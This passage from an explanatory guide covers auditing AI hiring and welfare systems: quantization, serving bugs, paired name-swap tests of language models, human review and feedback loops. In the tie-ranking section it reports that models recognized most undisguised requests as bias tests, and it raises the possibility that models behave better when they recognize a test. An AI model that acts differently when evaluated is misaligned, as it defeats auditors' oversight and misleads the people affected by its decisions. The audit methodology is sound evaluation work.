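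*When LLMs get significantly worse* proposes McNemar's test for deciding whether such a loss is more than chance. The test counts only the answers that quantization changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If quantization does no overall harm, changes in either direction are equally likely. A split at least as bad as 193 worse to 129 better would then occur well under 0.1% of the time, so the 8-bit version in the first row really is less accurate. A split at least as bad as 436 to 430 would occur about 43% of the time. The test correctly finds no evidence of lower accuracy there, but 436 answers still became wrong, which matters to the people they concern.

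For the hiring model, the tester should also sort the flips by group. Suppose restarts never flip more than 5 of the 800 test decisions, but quantization flips 31. With quantization, 14 women lose an interview and 4 gain one, while 6 men lose one and 7 gain one. The women's selection rate falls from 34% to 31% and the men's stays at 52%, so the impact ratio drops from 0.65 to 0.59. Accuracy could stay at 82%. Blagojevich and Sunderland did not compare demographic groups, so their results don't show how common this pattern is.

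### Faults in a live service

Serving software can also have ordinary bugs. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, describes three bugs that made its AI model Claude worse for some users that August and September.

The first fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but a routine change in how the company spread traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so the fault kept affecting the same people. The second fault, a configuration error, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

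The third bug involved number formats. Claude writes by repeatedly calculating a probability for each possible next word, or part of a word. The program calculated these probabilities in 16 bits, but a compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Different parts of the system then got different results for which word was most likely, and the most likely word was sometimes dropped. Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. When they removed the workaround in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, they exposed another bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The shortcut gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Turning on debugging tools could also make the bug appear or disappear.

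Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The routing fault would have been hard to detect anyway. If 800 test requests had been sent through the live service when the fault began, about 6 would have gone to the wrong server. Even if all 6 had failed, accuracy would have fallen by less than one percentage point, which is within normal random variation. A test on a correctly configured server would have missed the fault. Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on its production systems.

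Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces complaints about its programming tool to three changes in the product around the model. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another was meant to clear old reasoning once after an hour's inactivity, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn. The third was an instruction to write shorter answers, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. The API, which gives outside developers direct access to the model, was unaffected, so testing the model through it would not have revealed any of these faults.

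The reasoning bug passed Anthropic's code reviews, automated tests and internal use. An internal experiment made it harder to reproduce, and another change hid it in most sessions. In response, the company had more of its staff use the exact public version.

Outside developers face similar faults in the engines they use. *Ekka* (University of Washington, 2026) describes a tool for diagnosing bugs that make the engines vLLM and SGLang return well-formed but wrong answers. On 17 real bugs, the tool's first diagnosis was right 80% of the time. It has also found four new bugs that the engines' developers confirmed.

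### Testing the version that will run

The employer should run its final tests on the system that will score applicants, with the same number format, engine, chip and batch settings. If it plans to quantize the model, it should do so before the final accuracy and group tests. Real applications arrive together, so the test should also send them in realistic batches instead of one at a time.

The tester can score the same records again in strict FP32 and list every applicant whose result differs between the two runs. Based on the computing times and rental price that Zhang and Chu report, scoring 5,000 records this way with the 24B model would cost about $2, not counting the time to load the model.

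Zhang and Chu warn that a company could choose whichever configuration passes its audit. They propose that the auditor decide which configurations count before seeing any scores, run each at least twice, and report the lowest and highest values of every measure. If some configurations pass and others fail, the auditor should test the one in use or narrow the list. As with repeated training runs, each figure still needs its own confidence interval.

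An employer that rents a model from another company may not be able to control or even see these settings. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reports in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that its model Kimi K2 performs inconsistently across the services that offer it. Its later announcement, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, describes tests for those services. One test requires long answers, because short benchmarks can hide damage from quantization and faults in how a server stores its earlier work.

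The employer can do something similar by keeping a fixed set of applications, including plenty that score near 0.60, and sending it through the live service every week. It should also do this after any update to the model, engine or chip. If more decisions change than normally do between repeated runs, it should stop using the new scores until someone finds out why.

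## Paired tests: checking outputs when the right answer is unknown

The weekly check on the live service compares a system's decisions with its own earlier ones, so testers don't need to know the right answers. They can extend this idea by changing an application in one chosen way, scoring it again and checking whether the two scores are related as they should be. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

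Zhang and colleagues explain paired tests with the sine function, for which sin(x) = sin(π − x). A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can run a program on 0.7 and again on π − 0.7. If the results differ by more than a rounding error, the program has a fault. The rule relating the two results is called a metamorphic relation, and the second input is called a follow-up test case. A program that returned 0 for every input would also pass, which is why *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a tool for testing learned decision rules, calls such relations necessary but not sufficient.

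### Relations for code, accuracy and fairness

For the hiring model, a tester might write down these relations:

| Purpose | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Score the same applications in a different order | Each score stays the same, apart from rounding |
| Code | Rename a column and retrain with the same seed | The decisions stay the same |
| Accuracy | Save an application as a different file type | The score stays the same |
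| Accuracy | Add a skill the job requires | The score does not fall |
| Fairness | Replace a man's name with a woman's | The score stays the same |

Six simple relations like these exposed bugs in three machine-learning tools, according to *Prioritization of Metamorphic Relations to reduce the cost of testing* (2022).

*A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) lists 21 relations and separates necessary properties from expected ones. If renaming a column changes the decisions, the code almost certainly has a bug. If adding a required skill lowers a score, the code may be correct but the model may have learned a poor rule. The employer might also defend the lower score, for instance if overqualified people tend to leave.

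Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested the relation about skills on four large language models. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, removing up to three required qualifications from some and adding up to three preferred ones to others. For a software job, the model MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé an average score of 72.0 out of 100. The score fell to 59.5 without three required skills and rose to 81.2 with three extra ones, as it should. When the researchers asked for a yes or no instead, the model shortlisted every version every time. It would have passed a test of the relation because no decision moved in the wrong direction, even though it shortlisted résumés that lacked required skills.

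### Generating people to test

Writing hundreds of cases by hand is slow, so researchers have built tools that generate them. Themis, which Galhotra, Brun and Meliou introduced in 2017, works on tables of features. The tester lists the values each feature can take, and Themis picks from them at random to create a fictional person. It then changes only the protected attribute and runs the program on both versions. It repeats this until it has a precise estimate of the share of people for whom the program's decision changes.

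CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, tests systems that process text. The tester writes a template such as "[name] managed a team of [number] people", and the tool fills in the blanks from lists. Some of its tests have a known answer. Others change the input in a way that should either leave the output the same or shift it in a known direction.

Randomly generated test data can include people who could not exist. Suppose age ranges from 20 to 64 and experience from 0 to 44 years, and nobody starts work before 18. If a tool picks the two numbers independently, about 45% of its people will have more experience than their age allows. The training data contains no one like them, so the model's decisions about them mean little. Including them can also make a real problem look smaller. If changing the protected attribute flips 4% of decisions about possible people and none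 about impossible ones, the tool will report an overall rate of 2.2%.

Starting from real applications avoids this, but privacy rules often prevent companies from sharing them. For *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 4,019 freelancer profiles based on patterns in 660,000 real ones. They gave 669 of them a twin that differed only in gendered wording. The invented profiles were longer than real ones but less varied, with a vocabulary of 22,000 words compared with 33,000 in a real sample of the same size. Even so, some search models ranked the two versions differently in languages where job titles and adjectives have a gender, a problem that an audit in English alone could miss.

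Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that a language model that rewrites a résumé for another group may also change how qualified the person seems. Most of them work for the staffing firm ManpowerGroup. Their method first writes a neutral résumé, then adds the group signal. They also include candidates who don't fit the job, because a biased system can promote an unqualified person as well as reject a qualified one.

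### Building the pairs for a name audit

Economists have long tested human employers by sending them fictitious résumés that differ only in the name. Suppose an employer wants a large language model to read each application and recommend whether to interview the applicant. A tester can audit the model the same way by taking 1,000 past applications, removing the names and making two copies of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The tester should use dozens of names, so that one unusual name can't determine the result, and put each group's names on strong and weak applications equally often.

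A program should then compare the copies and reject any pair that differs in anything else. For *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues ran such a check on 29,808 versions of 2,484 résumés.

Mistakes at this stage can look like discrimination. In a side experiment in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), the schedule accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96 out of 5, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. Rewording the instructions seemed to produce a penalty for Black names of about a third of a standard deviation. The penalty disappeared when Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same applications.

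### Repeated calls, swapped order and several wordings

Next, the tester resends each application unchanged to measure the noise floor. Language models choose words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the likeliest word, numerical differences between runs can change an answer.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to pick the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, and repeated each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict. This figure probably overstates the randomness in an ordinary screening task, because the answers were deliberately close in quality and Yagubyan shuffled their order between calls. On average, a majority vote needed 11 calls to match the 50-call verdict 95% of the time.

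If the model compares applicants or chooses from a list, the tester should also repeat each question with the order swapped. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. Vohra and Ravikiran found a small advantage for the applicant listed first, so a tester can't assume which position a model will favor.

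The answer format makes a large difference too. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) audited 12 models on standard bias questions with three possible answers. Swapping two of the answers changed between 0.0% and 72.6% of choices. The highest rates came from general-purpose models that had to reply with an option's letter. Models built to score each option directly mostly stayed below 10%.

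A model's answer can also change with the wording of the question. In *BiAxisBias* (May 2026), Gan, Dong and Li asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 statements containing stereotypes, using five questions that meant the same thing. The answer changed at least once for 274 of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement (17.1%). Some of this is noise, because an answer can vary on each of the five calls even if the wording stays the same. On a subset of the statements, 10.5% of answers changed across three wordings, compared with 6.3% across three identical calls. The difference of about 4 percentage points has a 95% interval from 1.0 to 7.5.

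A tester can reduce this problem without making more calls. With 200 answers per model, a bias score from a single prompt template differed by an average of 10.6 percentage points from the score over all 360 templates, which also varied the task and point of view. When Gan and colleagues spread the 200 answers at random across the templates, the error fell to 1.9 points.

### The paired difference

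Let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number in which only the man's version gets an interview, and *c* the number in which only the woman's does. Then

gap = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error = √[ b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n ] ÷ n

and the 95% interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the gap to 1.96 above it. Pairs in which both versions get the same answer add nothing to *b* or *c*.

Counting the decisions that flip when a name is changed can miss a bias in the direction of the flips. Suppose that changing the name flips 60 of 1,000 decisions, 45 in favor of men and 15 in favor of women, while repeating identical calls flips 50. The totals are close, but the name change produces a gap of 3.0 percentage points in favor of men, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.5. By McNemar's test, which compares the flips in each direction, a split as uneven as 45 to 15 would occur by chance well under 0.1%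 of the time.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If several pairs use the same application or job advertisement, the tester should treat them as a cluster when calculating the interval.

Before accepting a result of no bias, the tester should also check that the audit could have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran tested their audit on rankings they had altered to contain a known disparity. When they planted a disparity of 0.50 standard deviations, the audit's estimate was 0.48. When they planted 0.10, the estimate was 0.08, but its interval included zero, so the audit could easily miss a disparity that small.

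### An audit of 14 language models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (June 2026) audited 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They made four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 US advertisements for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They gave each model one applicant at a time and asked it to answer yes or no to a phone interview.

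GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap is 510 ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, with an interval from 1.82 to 2.43. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names. Nine favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had no significant gap. The results for two companies' models show how much the gap varied:

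| Model | Released | Gap in favor of White names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | March 2026 | −0.14, not significant |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | November 2024 | −0.16, not significant |

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

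Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between model generations. They suggest that developers' adjustments after initial training first pushed models toward minority names and later toward neutrality. But the evidence for a reversal comes from a single 2023 model, and the audit didn't test what caused the change. Meta's two models, released four months apart, differed by nearly 3 points, so size or other differences between models may matter as much as age.

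Gao and colleagues also say that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeds the 1.6 points found among human employers in the experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications. That figure comes from comparing applications sent to the same employer. Keita and colleagues give the experiment's overall gap as 2.1 points, which would make the model about as biased as the employers.

Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, but most of these differences canceled out in the average gap. Gao and colleagues used one prompt and treated answers at temperature 0 as fixed, so their results don't show how many of the differences would have appeared from running the same input twice.

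### Why other audits disagree

Three other audits from the autumn of 2026 reached different results:

| Audit | Models | What differed within a pair | What the model gave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vohra and Ravikiran, September | 5 | Name | Rating, yes or no, or ranking | No significant difference in 36 planned comparisons |
| Keita and colleagues, November | 5 | Name, pronouns and descriptive wording (also affiliations, for race) | Salary estimate | Men 1.0% to 2.8% higher; race gaps varied by model |
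| Roy and colleagues, November | 4 | Indian first names and surnames | Score out of 100 | No significant difference by caste category |

Part of the disagreement comes from sample size. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B favored Black names by 1.04 points. Vohra and Ravikiran tested the same model on only 120 yes-or-no hiring decisions for Black names and 120 for White names, so a gap of 1.04 points would be about one decision. Sample size can't explain everything, because Vohra and Ravikiran's five models together had a gap of −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. Their study also used 12 detailed profiles, where Gao and colleagues used thousands of short ones, and it included some models that Gao and colleagues didn't test.

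The result of a paired test can also depend on what the model is asked. DeepSeek-V3.1 favored women by 2.12 points when Gao and colleagues asked whom to interview. When Keita and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model for salary estimates, its estimates were about 2% higher for men. The two audits may have used different versions, but a single model could easily favor women for interviews and still reproduce the pay gap in its training text. An employer that uses a model for both tasks should audit it on both.

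Keita and colleagues also changed more than the name. Their male versions described the applicant with words such as "decisive" and "technical lead", and their female versions used words such as "empathetic" and "people manager". To separate these effects, they paired each set of names with each set of descriptions on 300 résumés. When the models played an ordinary recruiter, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary by $911 to $1,208 in three of the four models and had no significant effect in the fourth, GPT-4o-mini. The masculine descriptions raised the salary in all four. Attributing the whole gap to the name would therefore overstate the name's effect.

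An average across occupations can hide gender gaps within them. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment with 35,280 generated résumés for 98 occupations. The average gap between men's and women's screening scores was near zero, but women scored lower in some male-dominated occupations and higher in some female-dominated ones.

### When every answer is a tie

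In a study of charitable aid, models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test in advance and sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to check for the same reversal, but they did not find it.

In one part of the experiment, each model ranked four copies of an application with names from four racial groups. Every model declared a tie every time. The models also declared a tie every time when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties are not specific evidence of equal treatment by race. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described 89% of both kinds of request as tests of fairness or bias.

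Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by putting applications of different quality in each request and rotating the names, so that every group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. The models then identified only 2% of the requests as bias tests and stopped ranking applications as tied. No racial difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Listing an application first raised it by 0.11 places in the ranking. This effect was about twice as large as the largest demographic difference, although the data can't rule out that the two are equal.

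An "unknown" option can hide a preference in the same way. The commercial model Jev chose it for 99.5% of the ambiguous questions that Mozo Quesada and colleagues asked, so it appeared nearly unbiased, but the probabilities it gave the other answers still leaned toward the stereotype. Their audit cites another study in which removing the option turned such abstentions into confident stereotyped answers. An employer that plans to require yes-or-no answers should therefore test the model without an "unknown" option.

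### What a name swap can miss

Names can suggest social class, education and citizenship as well as race, so a difference in results between two sets of names may not be due to race alone. Using many names helps only if they don't all carry the same association. Vohra and Ravikiran left out each of their 40 name pairs in turn, and no main result moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations. This rules out a single odd name as the explanation, but the results could still reflect class. An employer may not need to separate class from race before acting, since nobody should lose an interview because of the class or race their name suggests. A researcher who wants to know the cause would need names matched for class.

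Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Vohra and Ravikiran couldn't measure this, because the requests the models recognized were also the ones with identical applications, where a tie is a reasonable answer. Showing one application at a time seems to keep models from recognizing the test, since no model described such a request as a bias test unless the question suggested it. The test should also use the employer's own instructions and job advertisement. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which realistic context revealed gaps of up to 12 points in favor of Black and female applicants, even though the prompts told the models not to discriminate.

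The most serious limitation is that swapping names can't reveal proxies. A model that ignored names but marked people down for employment gaps would pass every name test, even if far more women than men had such gaps. Résumés contain many such clues. In the experiment described in Bot Mutiny, a program still identified the intended gender of 81% of the résumés after the researchers removed direct references to gender. The pymetrics games contained no names, yet Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in the games' results.

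Testers can pair applications that differ in a suspected proxy for gender, such as an employment gap or attendance at a women's college, but they have to decide which differences should count. Chen and colleagues distinguish causal fairness, which requires the decision to stay the same when only the protected attribute changes, from counterfactual fairness, which also changes whatever depends on that attribute. To apply counterfactual fairness to a woman's application, a tester would have to work out how her education and career might have differed if she had been a man, which her résumé doesn't show. Comparing selection rates among real applicants avoids that guesswork and includes the effect of every proxy, but it doesn't identify which proxy caused a gap.

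## Human reviewers, pilots and feedback after release

In many organizations, a person sees the model's output and makes the final decision. Suppose the hiring model recommends 260 of 500 men and 102 of 300 women, as it did on the test set, which gives an impact ratio of 0.65. If recruiters also read the rejected applications and add 10 men and 30 women, 54% of the men and 44% of the women get interviews, and the ratio rises to 0.81. If they read only the recommended applications and turn down 26 men and 21 women, the ratio falls to 0.58. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference, because the model is the same in both cases.

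### Admissions officers and a randomly chosen score

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice between two similarly accurate models affected who got into a selective US university. Both models learned to predict admission from past applications, one using only the 2020–21 admissions cycle and the other using that cycle and the one before. On a later set of applications, their AUCs were 0.81 and 0.82.

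Each model placed applicants in deciles from 1 to 10, with 10 the most likely to be admitted. For each of 19,545 applications in the next cycle, admissions officers saw the decile from one model, chosen at random, and didn't know which model had produced it. Because models trained on slightly different records can score the same person differently, the two models placed 14,305 applicants (73.2%) in different deciles.

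Among those applicants, about 4.4% got in when officers saw the higher decile and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference was 0.42 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 1.1, so it could easily be due to chance. Wider disagreements between the models did not produce consistently larger effects. Showing officers the higher decile also did not help applicants whom at least one model had put in decile 9 or 10.

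Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions. That is fair in percentage points, but the experiment can't rule out an effect of one point, and so few of these applicants were admitted that one point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

It also doesn't show how the officers used the scores. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed decile, which Lee and colleagues take as evidence that the scores mattered. But the models had learned to predict officers' decisions, so the same pattern would appear if nobody had looked at the scores. The officers may have used the scores but discounted small differences, or they may have ignored the scores and so missed any useful warnings in them.

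### When a score decides which applications people read

The university used the deciles to help officers decide which applications to read early or look at again. It did not admit or reject anyone on a score alone. If it had instead discarded everyone in deciles 1 to 5, the random draw would have decided whether an officer read the application of someone with a 7 from one model and a 5 from the other. Officers could not have corrected a mistaken rejection, because they would never have seen the application. Ana would have the same problem if the employer's recruiters read only applications that score 0.60 or more.

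Scores can also have more influence when a person decides every case. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. According to Lee and colleagues, these Virginia judges were still lenient toward young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time.

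### Child protection in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores reports of possible child abuse or neglect, and workers decide which families to investigate. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made by itself:

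| Share investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The last row assumes that the county would have investigated every child in the tool's high-risk category. Compared with that rule, the workers narrowed the racial gap by 10.8 points. But the first two rows are almost the same. The study is therefore good evidence that workers did not pass on the tool's disparity, but weak evidence that introducing the tool made their decisions fairer.

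Stapleton and colleagues first published slightly different figures, with gaps of 20 and 9 points. They repeated the analysis after the county sent corrected data. The finding about race held, but the comparison of accuracy reversed. The tool alone was right more often than the workers in the first analysis (51.0% against 46.5%) and less often in the second (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

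Other research also suggests that people and tools can improve on each other. Lee and colleagues cite a study of child-welfare screening in which workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In the field experiment *Better Together?* (2025), giving child-protection workers access to a tool reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

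### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky's judges had the opposite effect. The state's risk tool was a checklist that added points for factors such as earlier convictions or a pending case. In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider the resulting risk level and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could override the default if they gave a reason.

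Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, examined 383,080 bail decisions about men from 2009 to 2013. Judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and differences in risk level did not explain the gap. Molyneaux (2024), in *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, notes that the gap was not visible before the law took effect.

Part of the statewide gap between Black and white defendants arose because judges in whiter counties adopted the default more readily. Such differences between counties can create a statewide gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

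Geography and other differences between judges explained most of the change for low-risk defendants. For moderate-risk defendants, a gap remained even when Albright compared decisions by the same judge in the same month and accounted for charges and criminal history. Albright considers this suggestive evidence that judges interpret the same risk level differently depending on the defendant's race.

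The wording on the screen may matter as much as the score. Albright (2025) estimated in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the recommendation increased judges' lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, although the risk calculation had not changed. Judges may have expected less blame for a bad outcome if they had followed official advice. An employer should therefore test the exact screen its recruiters will use, because "recommended for interview" could influence them more than "0.62".

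A forecast based on the tool alone would also have exaggerated the law's effect. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. The actual rate rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%.

Averages can also hide differences between reviewers. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 10% of the judges they studied beat an algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Most of the others did no better than random overrides would have.

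### A hiring service examined stage by stage

Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service, finds candidates for local employers. Its staff turn each vacancy into search terms, and a commercial platform called TalentClue returns matching profiles. A staff member then shortlists candidates for the employer. In *Applied and Filtered* (August 2026), Galdón-Clavell audited about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

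Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less balanced:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
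| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted. The data included no candidates aged 55 and over, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The service may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the records.

None of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates reached an employer, but this is weak evidence because so few candidates did that even at the rate for Spanish candidates, only one or two would have. The shortlisting figures are stronger evidence, since about 10 of the 285 were shortlisted and 34 would have been at the men's rate. The overall balance between women and men is also less certain than it looks, because the service doesn't systematically collect results after it hands over a shortlist.

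TalentClue did not disclose how it matched and ranked candidates, how much weight it gave each signal, or the results of any fairness tests it had run. The platform let staff filter by sex and age, but the service kept no record of which filters or search terms they used, or which candidates their searches left out. The data also lacked candidates' skills and work experience. Galdón-Clavell therefore couldn't determine how much of each gap came from the candidates, the platform or the staff.

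The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining or deliberate correction. Shortlisting rates roughly halved over the same period, but the gap fell faster. An audit in one year would have misrepresented the other.

### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam wanted a model to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a wrong flag burdens the applicant. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) says the model, Smart Check, learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features and left out sex, nationality and age.

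The city chose to compare groups by the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports, which analyzed the model and results supplied by the city, found that the first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Among flagged applicants, however, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch had been flagged wrongly. By that measure, the city would have seen a bias against Dutch applicants instead.

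To correct the first gap, the data scientists reweighted the training records. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. They did the reverse for the other applications. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, and the gap almost disappeared in the city's tests. According to the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

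In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people for investigation than staff did, but wasn't much better at finding applications that deserved it. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold was too low. More than half the training records had the label "investigation worthy", while staff normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but wouldn't necessarily have removed the new bias.

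Some of the reversal could be due to chance. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be about 22% higher, but z would be only 1.4.

The accounts disagree about what staff did during the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the first screening by staff. The Pulitzer Center's story says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, and the register says an employee checked the ones the model flagged. This matters because the city could compare the model with its staff on the same applicants only if both assessed every application.

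Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. This kept an unproven model out of use but returned screening to staff, who, according to the city's own analysis, had also been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

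### How decisions become training data

Smart Check learned only from people whom staff had investigated. If the city had adopted and later retrained it, the new version would have learned partly from people whom Smart Check had picked to investigate.

Suppose a city receives 1,000 applications a year from each of two districts, and 10% of the applications in each contain a serious error. It can investigate 200 a year and chooses them at random within each district. In the first year it happens to investigate slightly more in the north. A model trained on the number of errors found rates the north as riskier, so the city sends three-quarters of its investigators there:

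| Year | Investigated, north | Investigated, south | Errors found, north | Errors found, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 90 | 11 | 9 |
| 2 | 150 | 50 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 150 | 50 | 15 | 5 |

From the second year on, the north appears to have three times as many errors, and each year's records seem to confirm it. Dividing the errors by the number of investigations gives 10% in both districts, which shows that the north doesn't have a higher error rate. This correction works only because the city picked applications at random within each district. If a model picks the applications it rates most suspicious, the people investigated no longer represent the other applicants.

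As with the sepsis alerts, a prediction can help cause the outcome used to judge it. Stapleton and colleagues raise this problem for the Allegheny tool, because a high score might prompt an investigation that leads to a child entering foster care.

### Missing outcomes for rejected people

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article about bail, points out that only lenient decisions produce visible mistakes. A judge finds out if a released defendant fails to appear in court but never learns whether a detained defendant would have appeared.

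Because the employer has no ratings for applicants it rejects, a model's mistake can also go uncorrected. Suppose 60% of people with a career gap would do good work, compared with 55% of other applicants. The employer's records include only ten people with gaps, and four of them have good ratings. Four or fewer would occur by chance about 17% of the time. The model learns to give people with gaps low scores, and the employer stops hiring them. The next training set has no new ratings for people with gaps, so those ten records remain the only evidence.

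If eight of the ten had received good ratings instead, the employer would have hired more people with gaps, and their ratings would have lowered the estimate toward 60%. Later ratings therefore tend to correct errors in a group's favor, but errors against it can last indefinitely.

The employer can recover some of the missing information by interviewing a random sample of the applicants its model rejects, without telling recruiters the applicants' scores. If it interviews 50 of 1,000 rejected applicants and recruiters want to hire 10, about 200 of the 1,000 were probably worth hiring, with a 95% interval from roughly 90 to 310. Hiring some of them would also provide ratings for the next training set. Courts could hardly release high-risk defendants at random, so some of those defendants' outcomes will stay unknown.

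### What to monitor

For a hiring system, the employer would need to keep these records from the first day:

| Record, by group | What a change could reveal |
|---|---|
| Applicants, including those with missing data | Different people are applying |
| Scores and the model's recommendations | The model, software or applicants have changed |
| Recruiters' overrides in each direction | Recruiters are correcting a disparity or adding one |
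| People remaining after each stage | One stage has a gap that the final totals hide |
| Later job ratings, and how many are missing | The model's predictions are getting worse |

Small monthly samples can cause false alarms. If 100 women apply each month and the model recommends 34% of them, chance typically moves that rate by about 5 percentage points. Combining several months gives a steadier rate, but a real problem then takes longer to show.

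Galdón-Clavell recommends deciding in advance which limits trigger a review, and recording the search terms and other choices staff make. Buyers should also require access to the vendor's documentation, test results and operating data before signing a contract, since Barcelona Activa could not get this information afterward.

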